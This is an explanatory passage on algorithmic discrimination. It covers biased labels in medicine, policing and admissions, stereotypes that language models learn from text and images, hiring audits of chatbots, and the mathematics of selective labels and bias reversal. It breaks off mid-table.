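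In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. Suppose two women of the same age have the same creatinine level, and the formula gives the white woman a score of 18. It multiplies the Black woman's score by 1.159, which raises it to about 20.9. The white woman can start building up waiting time, but the Black woman can't until her kidneys get worse or she starts dialysis. Any model later trained on their files would also learn from a record that made the Black woman look healthier.

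In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new kidney-function formula that leaves out race, which is still the recommended formula in the United States. The national transplant network banned race-based formulas from its waiting list in 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to find Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and credit them with the lost time. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,300 people had gained an average of about two years of waiting time, and that more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant.

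The new formula also makes errors that differ by race. When Lesley Inker and colleagues tested both formulas against direct measurements of kidney function in 2021, the old one typically overestimated Black patients' function by 3.7 units and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimated Black patients' function by 3.6 units and overestimated other patients' by 3.9. Dropping race from the formula ended an explicit difference in treatment but did not reduce the error for everyone. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the differences between groups.

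Somebody also has to record a person's race. In the New York stop records, officers wrote down their impression of the person's race after the stop. Mistakes in recorded race can hide a disparity, as they did in the Michigan child protection files.

### Medical spending as a measure of illness

A faulty label can do more damage than a faulty feature, because the model is trained to reproduce the label. The best-known example comes from software that American health systems use to find patients for extra care, such as help from a dedicated nurse. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published a study of one widely used product in *Science*, using the risk scores and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

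The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Black patients also had worse test results than white patients with the same score, including less well controlled blood pressure and diabetes.

The software's label was the cost of each patient's care, and race was not one of its features. Cost served as a proxy for illness because sick people generally cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The model therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted spending accurately for both groups.

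A developer who checked only whether the software predicted its label would have found nothing wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost similar amounts. The disparity appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with the patients' health.

To estimate how much this mattered, the team simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

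They also trained three new models on the same features, changing only the label.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of patients who were Black, but it stayed below the 46.5% in the simulation, which used patients' actual illnesses rather than predictions.

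The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without a more sophisticated algorithm.

The new label is flawed too, because a hospital records a chronic condition only after somebody diagnoses it. Patients who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are. The test results in the original study help because they depend less on a doctor's judgement, but patients have to attend a clinic to be tested.

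The software could have produced this result even if its designers had no prejudice. Prejudice among doctors may have contributed to the lower spending by affecting which treatments they offered. But spending is also lower for patients who can't get time off work or transport to a clinic, even when they have insurance, and some patients may avoid care because they don't trust it. The study could not determine how much each factor contributed.

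### Arrest as a measure of offending

Courts in many parts of the United States use risk assessments to help decide whom to release. The scores are supposed to show how likely someone is to commit another crime, but the label in the data is usually whether the police arrested that person again. Police arrest some innocent people and never catch many people who commit crimes.

Ample evidence shows that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police find largely by looking for them. If officers then return to the places where they made arrests, the arrest records can become even more skewed. Some researchers therefore prefer to use only arrests for violent crime. Police have less discretion over these arrests, and the racial mix of the people arrested roughly matches victims' descriptions of their attackers.

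Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested whether arrests for violent crimes are as reliable a measure of offending as this suggests. They used police reports of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The reports included the offender's race even when police made no arrest, so the team could compare arrest rates for Black and white offenders.

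| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Across all these offences, police arrested 56% of white offenders and 42% of Black offenders. This is the opposite of what we would expect if police bias always increased Black arrests.

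Much of the gap in arrest rates reflects differences between places. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, Black and white offenders were about equally likely to be arrested. But Memphis accounted for half of the simple assaults by Black offenders in Tennessee and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders.

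Suppose a court system released 100 people in Memphis and 100 in Nashville, and 20 in each city went on to commit one simple assault. At these arrest rates, the records would show about 5 reoffenders in Memphis and 11 in Nashville. A model trained on them would rate people from Nashville as about twice as likely to reoffend. The same problem affects comparisons between crimes. Only about a quarter of the recorded rapes led to an arrest, so a model could badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders.

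Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, which would be discrimination against those victims, with or without conscious prejudice. Or residents who have learned to distrust the police may be less willing to help them, which could follow from earlier mistreatment even if today's officers are fair. The records contain too little about police effort or witnesses' cooperation to settle the question.

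The team also tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race on arrest by controlling for features of each crime, such as the use of a weapon. The estimated effect changed with the set of crimes they analysed, and sometimes reversed direction, so they drew no causal conclusion. The data also cover only crimes that police knew about, and mostly count Hispanic people as white. Even so, the data show that arrest is an unreliable proxy for violent offending, and that assuming the error always disadvantages the same group would not correct it.

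### Past admissions as a measure of merit

Labels based on spending or arrests at least depend on something that happened to the patient or the offender, but some labels only record the institution's own earlier decisions, as in the warehouse's hiring file. In the early 1980s, the medical school at St George's Hospital in London chose applicants for interview using a computer program whose labels were the school's own earlier decisions.

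The school received far more applications than it had places. To save time and make selection more consistent, a member of staff developed the program from the school's past decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes the earlier admission files as the program's training data. The program weighed the facts on each form to reproduce the selectors' choices, and in tests it agreed with them 90% to 95% of the time.

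The program also reproduced the selectors' treatment of women and of applicants with non-European names. After two doctors at the school complained, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality investigated and found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost 3 on average. As many as 60 people a year may have missed an interview as a result. As Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, the *British Medical Journal* concluded in 1988 that the program had only reproduced the selectors' existing bias.

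The program's high rate of agreement with its selectors was therefore not evidence that it chose well. The school wanted to find people who would make good doctors, but its files recorded only which applicants the selectors had liked. Even a careful comparison of students' later results would have had the problem of selective labels, because the files could not show how rejected applicants would have performed.

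Neither the person who wrote the program nor the staff who ran it needed to be prejudiced for it to discriminate. The selectors before them had treated applicants differently by sex and apparent origin, but the files don't show whether they disliked the applicants they treated worse, doubted that they would finish the course or preferred people like themselves. Automating the selectors' choices made the discrimination easier to measure, because investigators could read the 15-point penalty directly from the program, whereas the selectors had never had to write down how much a name counted.

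## How texts and images carry stereotypes into language models

The program at St George's learned from the school's files on its own applicants. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, including web pages, books, news stories and forum posts. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and a computer adjusts it when the prediction differs from the label, which is the word the writer used. If writers usually follow "the nurse said that" with "she", the model learns to predict "she", whether the writers were describing real nurses, repeating a stereotype or making fun of one.

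### Why text is not a census

People mostly write about what they think is worth mentioning. In 2013 the computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias. In the text they examined, "murdered" appeared far more often than "exhaled", although everyone exhales and very few people are murdered. Reporting bias also affects descriptions of people. A writer who assumes that nurses are women may write "male nurse" but would rarely write "female nurse". Counting only those two phrases would wrongly make it seem that most nurses are men.

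Some groups also write more than others. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) cites studies showing that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male. Journalists choose whom to quote. *The Gender Gap Tracker*, which monitors seven English-language Canadian news sites, found that women made up less than 30% of the people quoted between October 2018 and September 2020. Part of that gap may exist because more men hold the offices that reporters call for comment, but a model trained on the stories learns from the quotations whatever the cause.

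Developers then discard much of what they collect. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a widely used collection of English web pages. Its makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. Dodge's team used software to estimate the dialect of each page and found that this rule had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but about 6% of pages in white American English. The rule was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including some that were neither sexual nor offensive.

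These percentages are approximate because software that guesses dialect from vocabulary makes mistakes, but the difference is large. The filter applied the same rule to every page but had a disparate impact, removing a far larger share of some groups' writing. The model's information about those groups therefore came more from what other people write about them.

### Word embeddings

Researchers first measured stereotypes in large collections of text with word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, usually a few hundred. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers usually measure similarity by treating two lists as vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when the words are unrelated.

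Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published in 2017, turned embeddings into a version of the Implicit Association Test. Their test compares two sets of target words, such as men's and women's names, with two sets of attribute words, such as words for careers and families. For each target word *w*:

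*s*(*w*) = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

effect size = (average *s* for men's names − average *s* for women's names) ÷ standard deviation of *s* across all the names

Here is an invented example with four names.

| Name | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Paul | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
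| Amy | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Lisa | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The men's names average 0.05 and the women's −0.01, a difference of 0.06. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.05, so the effect size is 1.2, where the maximum for two sets of equal size is 2. Amy is closer to the career words than Paul is, so a large effect size doesn't mean that every name fits the pattern.

The team ran the test on embeddings trained on 840 billion words from the web. The effect size was 1.81 for the association of men's names with careers and women's names with families. It was 1.41 for the association of white Americans' names with pleasant words and Black Americans' names with unpleasant ones, nearly as large as the 1.50 for flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones.

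Some of the associations were accurate. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.90 between how strongly the embeddings linked an occupation with women and the percentage of its workers who were women. The same number can therefore reflect both a stereotype and a fact about the labour market. An embedding also can't show what any writer thought. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test combines explicit and implicit bias, since an openly racist page and a subtly slanted news story can both move a name closer to unpleasant words.

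In 2018 Nikhil Garg and colleagues applied the method to American text, training separate embeddings on each decade's books, newspapers and magazines from the 1910s to the 1990s. They then compared the results with census records of who did which jobs. As women entered an occupation, the word for it tended to move closer to words for women. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames changed from words such as "barbaric" and "monstrous" in the 1910s to "inhibited" and "passive" in the 1990s. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* notes that the team also found a strong correlation between occupations' gender associations in recent news text and the proportions of men and women working in them.

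A strong correlation doesn't rule out exaggeration. If women hold 60%, 70% and 80% of the jobs in three occupations, and a text describes 70%, 85% and 100% of the workers in them as women, the two sets of figures correlate perfectly even though the text exaggerates women's share of all three.

*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied the association test to Wikipedia in 82 languages and to other web text in 75. Associations of men with careers, maths and science were stronger in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries, so the strength of a stereotype in text is not a simple guide to how a country treats women.

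The Caliskan and Garg studies used an older kind of embedding that gave each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas a modern language model computes a new list for each sentence in which the word appears. But the studies established that a computer can learn stereotypes from ordinary writing without anyone labelling examples as stereotypes.

### Gender and age in online images

A photograph of a doctor usually shows the doctor's sex, which a sentence can leave out. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, tested whether this makes images more stereotyped than text. They collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "neighbour" and "carpenter", and paid 6,392 people to classify the faces. They scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For text, they measured how close the same words were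 to words for men and women in an embedding trained on Google News.

For the 685 occupations the researchers could match to official US employment figures, the average score was 0.08 in the workforce, 0.15 in the images and 0 in the news text. On this scale, 0.08 corresponds to 54% men and 0.15 to 57.5%. The images exaggerated men's share of these occupations, while the text understated it. The comparison between images and text is less reliable than the one between images and the workforce, because a position in an embedding isn't a percentage and the researchers had to rescale it. Other rescaling methods gave similar results.

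The team then asked 423 Americans to search Google for descriptions of occupations and rate which sex they associated with each. Some searched for images, others searched for news text, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the image group's gender associations were 0.06 stronger than those of either other group. The text group did not differ from the control group. On an Implicit Association Test afterwards, the image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group, but its difference from the text group was not statistically significant. These effects are small and came from one sitting, though people see far more images in ordinary life.

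In a 2025 study, Guilbeault and colleagues examined age, because nobody disputes how to measure it. The US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, but women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites. In sales, women were older than men in every census year the team examined, but they looked younger than men in Google's images.

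The team could also check real ages for celebrities. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. These pictures may accurately record whom film studios hire and still give a false impression of women's ages in general. The age gap in Google Images was somewhat larger for better-paid occupations, but the correlation was only 0.11.

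Text had a similar pattern. In GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age. The correlation was 0.87, which measures how closely the two associations go together but not how many years younger the training text makes women seem.

In another experiment, 459 people searched for images and estimated the average age of workers in different occupations. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so part of this difference may reflect what they already believed. People in the control group, who saw no pictures of workers, gave estimates about 2.2 years lower for occupations they thought of as mostly female. Searching for images widened this second gap by about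 0.8 years, which is a better estimate of the pictures' effect.

### Dialect and the limits of polite answers

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with human feedback. People rate its answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. This removes much of the open racism the model would otherwise reproduce, because raters recognise it.

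Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested how language models judge speakers when the text doesn't mention race. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to the same speaker using two dialects and judge the person behind each voice. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be", then compared the probabilities a model gave to different adjectives. If "lazy" had a 2% probability after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, the model would associate it twice as strongly with the dialect.

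The team tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". It associated speakers of the dialect most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, speakers of the dialect were also matched with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a short text was the only evidence, the text's dialect affected the outcome.

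| Imaginary decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

Courts don't decide cases from tweets, so these percentages show the direction of the association but can't predict verdicts. Another possible explanation is that the models marked down any unusual English. The *Nature* version, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), describes tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, in which a general penalty for unusual English did not adequately explain the result.

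The team's most striking claim is that these stereotypes were more negative than any recorded from people in an experiment. This is harder to assess because the human results come from studies between 1933 and 2012 that asked Americans explicitly about Black people, whereas the models were responding to particular tweets. Asking people to judge the same tweets would be a fairer comparison.

Human feedback did little to change the associations with dialect. The researchers compared GPT-3, which was not trained with human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was, rating the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named African Americans, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for dialect speakers, a change that was not statistically significant. The two models probably differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate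 the effect of human feedback. Larger models also had weaker stereotypes when African Americans were named, but stronger ones about the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out and train against the racism they can recognise, while parodies of Black speech and similar material remain in the training data. This would explain the pattern, but the team did not test the explanation by training a model without such material.

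### Passing one test and failing another

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch when their prompts named the groups. On a standard test, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the questions that invited it to guess from a stereotype, by saying there was not enough information. The team then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a list of words and asked them to write one of two group names after each word.

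Their bias score for a test about school subjects is:

bias = share of "girl" words that are humanities + share of "boy" words that are sciences − 1

In a typical answer, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" after five sciences and two humanities. This answer's score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means every word followed the stereotype.

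The models showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, most strongly on race. They showed no significant bias on names of Asian and Hispanic origin, and on sexual orientation they favoured gay people. When the choice was between "white" and "black", GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Some of this may come from the colour words themselves, since English speakers write of black moods and dark days without thinking of race. The bias was weaker, but still present, when the prompts used African names.

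The researchers also gave the models decisions to make. In one, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended which should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. It more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretary's job. It also tended to recommend people with Asian and Hispanic names for lower-status jobs, although the word test had found no significant bias for either group across the eight models. In other decisions, the models favoured gay candidates and showed no significant bias on body weight. The models refused to answer about 20% of the time.

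These prompts required the model to give one of the two people the worse job, so it could not treat them alike. An employer with two good applicants can interview both. The results therefore show which way a model leans when it has to choose, but not how many people it would unfairly reject.

### How far the comparison with people goes

People's answers can also differ from their conduct, as the Milwaukee employers' did, and Bai and colleagues designed their tests with this in mind. But in the large 2026 study of white Americans, direct questions predicted discrimination much better than indirect tests did, whereas for these language models direct questions are the poorer guide. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites further evidence that models' explicit and implicit biases often differ, and that training against explicit bias may leave implicit bias unchanged.

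One reason may be that developers train models on direct questions. A person's answer to "Are women worse at science?" usually draws on the same beliefs that affect whom the person hires, but a company can train a model to answer this question well without changing how the model sorts school subjects.

The word "implicit" also means something different for models. The Implicit Association Test measures how fast people respond, whereas the models' word test is another text prompt, which a model answers by the same process it uses to answer a question about equality.

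Researchers disagree about whether a model has attitudes. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback teaches models to mask racist attitudes, which suggests that the models still hold them. Bai and colleagues say they don't want to anthropomorphise the models or speculate about how their biases work. This caution fits the evidence better, because each experiment observed only a model's output or how likely that output was. Whether or not a model has attitudes, an employer who uses one that marks down Black candidates is discriminating against them.

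### Audits of hiring decisions

Audits have found that language models used in hiring sometimes favour men and white people, as one would expect from the training text, and sometimes disadvantage them. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used embeddings from three language models to match résumés to job descriptions, changing only the names. The models favoured résumés with white-sounding names in 85% of comparisons and those with Black-sounding names in 9%. They favoured women's names over men's in 11% of comparisons.

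In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues asked five chatbot models to score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but scored Black men lower than white men. The team estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. The same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added realistic details to hiring prompts, such as a description of the company and how selective it was. Every model they tested then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%.

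Differences in design could explain part of this disagreement. Wilson and Caliskan measured the similarity between documents, whereas the other two teams asked chatbots for a judgement. Developers had also trained the chatbots with feedback, which might have overcorrected for biases in the original training text, though neither audit shows that it did. Whatever the reason, an employer can't tell from a model's training text which group it favours.

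An average can also hide differences within a group. In June 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names they had matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The résumés it wrote for women made them 1.6 years younger and gave them 0.9 years less experience. (The reference letters it wrote for the experiment on systemic discrimination differed by sex too.)

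ChatGPT then scored the résumés out of 100. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored above young men. Each extra year of age added about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. This difference is small, but it could matter if an employer interviewed only the few top-scoring applicants. An audit that compared only the average scores of women and men would not show this pattern.

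Recent models' answers also still differ by race when the prompt names the race openly. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Claire, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked three recent models to play companions of different races and answer questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness, without mentioning any stereotype in the prompts. Asian male characters came out as more submissive than white ones in all three models. Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male characters came out as more aggressive than white ones in Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B, whose weights anyone can download, but not in OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Playing a character is a different task from choosing an employee, so these results don't predict how the same models would treat job applicants.

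Companies replace their models every few months, so the hiring audits described here tested models that are now old. Since models from the same period differed in whom they favoured, an employer would need to test the model it uses, with its own prompts and the kinds of application it receives.

### How models represent race

A model can respond to race even when a text doesn't mention it, because many other words carry information about it. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) studied how this works inside three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model processes a sentence, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify a person's racial group from these numbers. They then searched for neurons, the model's computing units, whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe.

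Some of the sentences came from real clinical notes. A few stated the patient's race, and others only hinted at it, such as by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. Probes trained on the direct statements picked out words such as "African" and "Asian". Probes trained on the hints picked out places and languages, such as Haiti for Black patients and Russia for white patients. Russian was the most common language recorded for the white patients in these notes. The two kinds of cue activated some of the same neurons. Information about race was therefore spread across many neurons and mixed with information about geography, language and culture.

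Some neurons had more troubling connections, including one in Qwen that Hu's team linked to Black patients and to the words "racist", "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". The team treat such connections as harmful, but this one could come from accurate writing about American history. We can't tell from a list of related words whether a model will use the connection to answer a question about segregation or to judge a patient.

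To test whether the neurons affected the models' answers, the researchers asked each model to guess patients' race from the hints alone. Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The researchers then reversed and amplified the output of the neurons linked to the group each model wrongly favoured. When they changed the neurons associated with direct statements of race, the models stopped making their usual mistake. At the mildest setting, Qwen correctly classified all the patients it had misclassified in this way, Llama about 80% and Mistral 75%, though Qwen had made the mistake only 27 times and Mistral 16 times. Changing the neurons associated with hints worked less well, perhaps because other parts of the network carried the same information. At the strongest setting, 63% of Qwen's answers no longer named any of the groups.

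The experiment shows that particular neurons can affect how a model labels a person, but it doesn't explain the results on dialect or hiring. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the neurons that affect a model's guess about a patient's race also influence its diagnoses or treatment decisions. A model may also need to represent race for legitimate reasons, such as answering a doctor's question about a disease that is more common in one group.

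## What a learning algorithm does with discriminatory records

One common way to fit a model to recorded labels, such as the warehouse's hiring decisions, is to make the total of the squared errors as small as possible. Suppose 100 past applicants had identical features and the warehouse hired 30 of them. If the model gives all 100 applicants the same prediction *p*, that total is

30(1 − *p*)² + 70*p*²

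which is smallest when *p* is 0.3. The model has learned how often the warehouse hired people like these, whatever the recruiter's reasons. More data or a better algorithm would bring its predictions closer to the recorded rate. If the recruiter discriminated, a more accurate model copies his discrimination more faithfully.

### Offences that police detect unequally

Suppose the label is arrest, and that police catch only some offenders and never arrest anyone innocent. Write *x* for a person's recorded features, *g* for the person's group and *d*(*g*) for the detection rate, which is the share of that group's offenders whom police catch. Then

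P(recorded | *x*, *g*) = P(true | *x*, *g*) × *d*(*g*)

The left side is the chance that the file shows an offence, and the first term on the right is the chance that the person committed one.

Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each include 1,000 offenders. If police catch 20% of the offenders in group A and 40% of those in group B, their records will show 200 offenders in A and 400 in B. A model trained on these records would estimate the risk at 2% for A and 4% for B, although the true figure for both is 10%. A court that released everyone with a predicted risk below 3% would release all of group A and nobody in group B.

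Developers normally test a model on records they kept out of its training. If they set aside half of each group here, they will find 100 recorded offenders in A and 200 in B, exactly as the model predicts. The test shows no error because the same police produced both the training records and the test records. Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017), in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights*, warn that this check can't reveal a bias that the whole sample shares. Only an outside source, such as a survey in which people report their own offending, could show that the groups behave alike.

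Real records also include arrests of innocent people, which the formula leaves out. If police wrongly arrested 1% of the 9,000 innocent people in group B, its recorded rate would rise from 4% to 4.9%. Unequal detection also does not always count against a minority, as Fogliato's team found with arrests for violent crime.

### Removing the group column

Deleting the column that records each person's group does not help at all if the remaining features identify the group. If everyone in group A lives in the north of a town and everyone in group B lives in the south, a model given only the district learns 2% for the north and 4% for the south, and each person gets the same score as before.

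Suppose that 80% of group A lives in the north and 80% of group B in the south. The north has 8,000 people from A, 160 of them recorded offenders, and 2,000 from B, 80 of them recorded offenders, so its recorded rate is 2.4%. The same arithmetic gives 3.6% for the south. The average prediction is then 2.64% for group A and 3.36% for group B, so deleting the column removes nearly two-thirds of the gap.

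Real files contain many features, and several that each weakly predict a person's group can together predict it well. The table includes a file with three features that each match a person's group 80% of the time, independently of one another.

| What the model can use | Average prediction for A | Average prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| The group itself | 2% | 4% |
| One feature that matches the group for 80% of people | 2.64% | 3.36% |
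| Three such features | 2.34% | 3.66% |
| Nothing related to the group | 3% | 3% |

Even where deletion helps on average, it shifts error onto different people. A member of group A who lives in the south now gets a score of 3.6% instead of 2%, because the model scores them like their neighbours.

Another assumption behind the table is that a person's chance of being detected depends on their group, not on where they live. If police instead catch more offenders in the south because they patrol it more heavily, the difference in detection depends entirely on district, and deleting the group column changes nothing. This matters for software that forecasts where crime will happen. PredPol, an American company that sold such software to police forces, said that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other systems, as The Markup (2021) reported. But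 location can be a proxy for race, and it also reflects where the police looked.

### When a biased search makes a group look safer

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, showed that a model trained on prejudiced decisions can reverse the prejudice when the labels are selective, contrary to the common summary "bias in, bias out."

Suppose police stop 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people whose recorded features are identical. Officers also notice how each person behaves, but they don't record it.

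| How the person behaves | People in each group | Carrying contraband |
|---|---|---|
| Very suspiciously | 100 | 50 |
| Slightly suspiciously | 300 | 30 |
| Normally | 600 | 6 |

Suppose officers search Black people who behave even slightly suspiciously, but white people only if they behave very suspiciously. The officers find contraband on 50 of the 100 white people they search and on 80 of the 400 Black people. What a model learns from these records depends on which label and rows the developer uses.

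| Label | Rows used | Learned rate, white | Learned rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband found | People searched | 50% | 20% |
| Searched | Everyone stopped | 10% | 40% |
| Searched and contraband found | Everyone stopped | 5% | 8% |

The true rate is 8.6% in both groups. A model trained only on the outcomes of searches rates white people as riskier, because officers searched Black people on weaker suspicion and a larger share of those searches found nothing. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. If the model is instead trained to predict who gets searched, it reproduces the officers' bias, just as the program at St George's reproduced the selectors' bias. The same happens if the developer treats everyone whom officers didn't search as innocent. This last case follows the detection formula, since officers found 80 of the 86 Black carriers but only 50 of the 86 white ones.

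#### What bias reversal requires

In Rambachan and Roth's model, an officer gains 1 from finding contraband, loses *c* on each search and gains an extra τ from searching a Black person. He searches a white person when the chance of finding contraband is at least *c*, and a Black person when it is at least *c* − τ. This is taste-based discrimination, but τ need not represent dislike, because an officer who misjudged *c* for Black people could behave in the same way.

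Reversal also requires the officer to use information that the file omits, such as behaviour in the example. If he relied only on recorded features, people with the same features would look the same to him. Searching more of them would not change the share of searches that succeeded, so no reversal would occur. The recorded outcome must be accurate too, because officers who planted drugs on Black people, or ignored drugs they found on white people, would bias the label directly.

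The theorem compares the same model under more and less biased police. As τ rises, the predicted risk for Black people with given features falls or stays the same, while the prediction for white people doesn't change. The theorem doesn't imply that Black people will get lower scores than white people, or that either group's scores will be right. In the example, the model that learns from searches greatly exaggerates the risk for both groups, because officers searched the people who looked most suspicious.

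The same reasoning applies when bias leads to fewer labels for a group. If a manager hires only outstanding Black applicants, his Black employees will do unusually well, and a model trained on employees' performance will favour Black applicants. Conversely, if a firm lowers its hiring standard to hire more people from a group, those it hires may do worse on average, and the model may give lower scores to later applicants from the group.

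In this setting, the reversal persists after race is deleted from the data if other features reveal race completely. If they reveal it only partly, the reversal may or may not persist, depending on whether the additional Black people a more biased officer searches have features more typical of Black or of white people. A rule against using race could therefore remove an advantage that the biased searches had given Black people in the model.

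#### The evidence for reversal

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They used half of the searches to estimate how likely each search was to find contraband, given the recorded features and the officer's stated reason for the stop. In the other half, they erased searches whose estimated likelihood fell below a chosen threshold, and varied the thresholds for Black and white people to simulate different amounts of bias. They then trained new models without the officers' stated reasons.

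The results matched the theory. As the simulated bias against Black people increased, a model trained on the outcomes of searches placed fewer Black people in the top half of predicted risk. A model trained on who was searched, or on who was both searched and carrying contraband, placed more of them there.

This shows that the effect can be large enough to appear in realistic data, but not that New York's officers chose searches this way, because Rambachan and Roth imposed the thresholds themselves. Goel's study of New York found that stops of Black people succeeded less often, which fits Rambachan and Roth's account. Lower success rates alone would not make a real system lenient, because many developers train on arrests or earlier decisions, which pass the bias on.

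### Unfairness that survives an adjustment

Developers who know that a model treats groups unequally can adjust it. One goal is equal opportunity, which means that people who deserve a favourable decision are equally likely to get one whatever their group. A lender can try to approve the same share of reliable borrowers in each group by setting a different cut-off score for each. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) showed that this can fail when the lender checks the result only against its own past loans.

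Suppose there are 100 reliable white borrowers and 100 reliable Black borrowers, with one person in each group at every credit score from 1 to 100. The lender approved white applicants who scored above 20 and Black applicants who scored above 60, so its file contains 80 reliable white borrowers and 40 reliable Black borrowers. The lender now wants a model that would approve 75% of the reliable borrowers in each group.

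| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
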